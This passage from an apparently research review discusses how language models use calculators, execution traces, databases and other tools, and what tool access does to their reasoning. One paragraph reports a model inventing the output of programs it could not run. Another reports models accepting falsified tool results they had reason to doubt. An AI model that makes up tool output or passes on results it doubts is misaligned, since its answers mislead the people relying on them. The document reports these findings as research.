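OccamLLM already provides exact arithmetic in a single step without any of this. Dugan and colleagues added it to a frozen Llama 3 because finetuning a language model can damage its existing abilities. Unlike the IGC, OccamLLM also handles square roots, logarithms and sines. Averaged over a range of mathematics tests, it did better than GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o could run code.

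In this design, Llama's own layers aren't trained with the exact results, so they never learn to build on them. The design therefore doesn't address Dietz and Klakow's other argument for pretraining, that a model could practise using a calculator as part of harder problems. Neither system provides a test of how much that practice would help.

### Records of running programs

Pretraining text usually includes a program's code but not what happens when it runs. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict both. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the variables as each line ran.

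*Debugging code world models* (2026) gives a short example of such a record, or execution trace. A program calls a function with the number 3, and the function adds 1. The trace lists x as 3, then y as 4, and finally z as 4 in the calling program. The model learns to predict each line that runs and the values that result, so the training text includes intermediate results that ordinary code leaves out.

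Meta's team added the traces in mid-training. To measure their effect, the team pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens and then continued with different mixtures for another trillion. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting what short Python functions return from 44.6% to 73.9%. After finetuning, the model could fix about the same share of real software problems with traces (18.4%) as without them (18.6%).

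The large gain came after 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, so whatever guesses the model had formed about program output didn't stop it from learning to trace. The team didn't train a model on traces from the beginning, though such a model might have done even better. The flat score on software problems is some evidence against the idea that practice with exact results will carry over to harder work, at least at this model size and after only finetuning. Training on records of an agent working in software projects did raise that score, to 22.1%.

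*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that the full-size model reliably predicts, line by line, how programs run without running them. But the model has no built-in interpreter. If a line multiplies 324 by 87332, the trace gives the product immediately afterwards without the intermediate steps, so the model has to predict the product's digits as it would in any other text.

### Worked steps from the start

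Breaking a calculation into smaller steps can make guessing unnecessary. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from random weights on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. The steps follow GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right, the order in which a language model writes.

For 147 + 255, the method adds the hundreds to get 3 and the tens to get 9, which makes 39 so far. The units add up to 12, so it writes 2 and adds 1 to the 9. That makes 10, so the 9 becomes 0, the 3 becomes 4, and the answer is 402. The model can write a provisional digit and correct it later, so it doesn't have to predict the carry.

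The trained model solved over 80% of 10,000 new problems with numbers of up to three digits. Its training examples covered less than 5% of the possible problems, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir also studied what the model learned first, by blocking its attention from one step of a solution to another and measuring how much worse its predictions became. Early in training, when it got fewer than 10% of the answers right, blocking attention to a step that the next one depended on already made predictions worse than blocking attention to an unrelated step. The model had learned how the steps fit together but still got many of the small sums inside them wrong.

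As accuracy rose to about 60%, the results of these small sums became easier to read from the model's last layers just before it wrote them. The researchers compare this to mental arithmetic. Dietz and Klakow argue that quick answers come first and get in the way of the procedure, but here the model learned the procedure first, and the quick answers made it more accurate. The study didn't include a model that learned bare answers before the worked steps, so it can't show whether the order mattered.

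The form of the steps matters a great deal. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) pretrained much smaller models on Wikipedia articles and then taught them arithmetic with worked steps. At first, the steps for division required the model to guess large multiples of the divisor, and it solved only 4% of the problems. Kasliwal replaced these steps with digit-by-digit long division and taught the operations in four stages. Accuracy on division by a single digit rose to 86.7%.

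The model still failed to multiply larger numbers. It got the products of single digits right, but the worked solution then required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. So even a worked solution can contain a step that the model can only guess. Its accuracy was also zero on four-digit numbers, which weren't in the training data, so the steps didn't carry over to longer numbers.

Kasliwal's models needed some ordinary text before they could learn arithmetic. With only 10 training steps on Wikipedia, they solved at most 2% of the test problems, often because they couldn't reproduce the format of a worked solution. One version of the model solved 33% with 20,000 steps but only 19% with 50,000. Another version dropped only from 36% to 33%, and the test had just 100 problems. The larger drop resembles the harm in step 4, but Wikipedia articles contain few sums to guess, and Kasliwal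 suggests a general loss of plasticity instead.

### Facts in a database

For facts, researchers have already done something close to what Dietz and Klakow propose. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn during pretraining to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in their weights. The researchers first used GPT-4o to label facts about people, places and other entities in sample texts. They then trained a small model on these labels, used it to label the whole pretraining text, and built the database from the labelled facts.

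The resulting models stated facts more accurately than ordinary ones and understood language about as well. A successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), replaces the database's fixed categories with a more flexible index, and the model learns when to search it while learning to predict text. This makes it more plausible that developers could also label enough text for a calculator, and that a model could learn to use the calculator without losing other abilities.

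There is a strong theoretical reason to keep facts outside the weights. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare the number of possible models with the number of possible sets of facts. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. Suppose there are N people, and attribute a of each person can take Vₐ values. To be able to store any possible set of facts, the model needs at least one setting for each set, so

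P ≥ (N/b) × (the sum of log₂ Vₐ over all attributes).

In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, or about 31 bits per person. They cite an estimate that language models store around 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the facts about a million people would take nearly 16 million parameters, or about four per fact. The small models they trained needed about eight parameters for each additional fact.

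A model with a database has no such limit, because it only has to copy the name from the question into a query and then copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can do this for any number of people, although the proof doesn't show that training will produce the right weights.

The storage limit doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a single rule is enough to compute any product. The argument for giving the model a calculator during pretraining must therefore depend on how hard that rule is to learn from ordinary text.

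One of their experiments also shows that early access to a tool doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to rely on it. They trained small models from scratch to query a database before answering. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models memorised them and did poorly when given a new database. With more facts, the models learned to use the query results, and could do so with new databases too. A model pretrained with a calculator might likewise memorise common products and learn to use the calculator only where memorising is too hard.

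### When the tool is missing

A model that always has a calculator may not learn to work without one. Zeng and colleagues found that RL can make models call tools too often. In the Stanford student project *Improving Tool Internalization for Small Models*, Bohacek and Zhang measured the effect of then removing the tool.

They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They finetuned a model with half a billion parameters on examples of calculator use, then gave copies of it different kinds of RL:

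| Calculator during RL | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Never available | 36.8% | 48.4% |
| Always available | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Gradually withdrawn | 36.8% | 48.8% |

When the calculator was unavailable, the copy that had always had one still produced calls to it in about two thirds of its attempts. It may have kept some ability to calculate but not used it, because it relied on calls that returned nothing. Gradually withdrawing the calculator prevented this, but also reduced the gain from having it.

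The test had only 50 problems, and Bohacek and Zhang trained each copy once. Another result suggests that much of the damage came before RL. A copy that was not finetuned on calculator use and had RL without a calculator scored 55.3% unaided, slightly higher than any finetuned copy scored with the calculator.

Examples of tool use can also harm larger models' reasoning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), finetuning on only such examples lowered a model's accuracy without tools from 54.3% to 34.1% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. The model wrote programs it couldn't run and invented their output. Adding examples of reasoning in plain text to the finetuning data brought accuracy back up to 49%.

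This dependence is avoidable. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes an RL method that gives separate credit to different segments of a model's answer. Two models trained this way scored almost the same as before on school mathematics without tools (91.4% against 91.6%, and 85.6% against 85.3%). These studies all added tools late, so pretraining with a tool could have a milder or more severe effect. A calculator inside the network is also less likely to be unavailable than an external program.

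### Better answers, weaker reasoning

Access to a tool can change how a model reasons. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which running code helps but isn't enough. Access to code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. But solutions written with code left out slightly more of the reference solutions' steps than those written without it (48.8% against 46.2%), and a model that scores individual steps rated the solutions lower.

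They call this tool-induced myopia. For example, a model may search numerically for the smallest value of an expression and report what it finds without proving that no smaller value exists. The answer can be right even without that proof. The gap in reasoning generally widened when models called the tool more often.

The average differences are small and vary between models. When GPT-5 compared pairs of solutions, it preferred those written without tools for five of the seven models, but for Claude Opus 4 it preferred those written with tools 58.6% of the time. A missing step can also mean that the model found a different valid method. Since the models wrote fuller arguments when they had no tool, the study shows a change in what they wrote rather than a loss of ability. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues reduced the problem by training a model to prefer solutions that use code to support an argument.

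Training a model with tools can improve its reasoning without them. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer for reading files and running programs. They then trained the models with RL on general reading tasks, with the documents stored as files.

After RL in the sandbox, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score without the computer rose from 46% to 51%, while the same kind of RL on text alone raised it to 48.5%. In chemistry, training in the sandbox raised the score by about a point, while training on text lowered it by four. The model also checked its work more often in plain text, using phrases such as "let's verify" 37 times per answer instead of 20. A larger model improved on most tests without the computer, but its score for following instructions fell by three points.

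Differences between the tasks may explain why this training helped while Bohacek and Zhang's did harm. In Countdown, the calculator does much of what the model would otherwise have to learn to do. In the sandbox, the model had to find the relevant files and decide what to do with them, and those habits are also useful without a computer.

Studies of models that can zoom in on images found smaller effects. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that used the zoom tool early in training and later dropped it ended 1.1 points above one that never had it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that accuracy without the tool was almost the same whether a model had trained with it (63.6%) or without it (64.4%).

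### What estimates are good for

Avoiding guesses altogether would also remove a way to detect that a calculator received the wrong numbers. Suppose a model is supposed to multiply 324 by 87,332 but drops the last digit. The calculator correctly returns 2,829,492 for 324 × 8,733. The model can detect the error if it estimates the intended product as roughly 300 × 90,000, or 27 million.

Checking the size of the result won't catch every error. If the model swaps the last two digits and sends 87323, the result is 28,292,652, which is about the right size. But the correct product must end in 8, and this one ends in 2. Size and last digit are the same partial rules that a model learns when it has to guess. They are too weak to produce the answer, but together they can rule out many wrong ones.

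The IGC could use such a check when it misreads a question, because an exact calculator can't detect that mistake.

If the calculator worked from the start of pretraining, the model would benefit less from learning these rules. It would probably still learn to estimate the size of results, because ordinary text is full of approximate quantities, and people write "about 28 million" more often than the full product. It might not learn rules about last digits, which have fewer other uses.

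A model that can estimate an answer may not use its estimate. When Yang and colleagues falsified the results of tools, models sometimes adopted a false result even after producing reasoning that cast doubt on it, or even the correct answer. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports similar behaviour with a tool that classifies items in a network. The models nearly always adopted the tool's output, and stronger models did so more often.

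When Yang and colleagues instructed models to verify tool results, the models accepted fewer false results and stayed nearly as accurate when the tool was right. Post-training methods in the same study helped only a little. A model therefore needs both a rough estimate and the habit of comparing it with the tool's result, and today's models often lack the habit.

Developers could keep the model able to estimate by switching the calculator off for part of the pretraining text, much as Bohacek and Zhang withdrew theirs during RL. The model would learn to guess on some texts and use exact results on others, with a signal showing whether the calculator was on. This would bring back the heuristics that Dietz and Klakow want to avoid, but the model would learn them alongside the correct method rather than before it.

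Dietz and Klakow's calculator accepts numbers only up to a fixed length, but they suggest that the model could also use it as a "very reliable approximator" for longer ones. They compare this to people, who do small sums in their heads and either estimate larger ones or use a tool.
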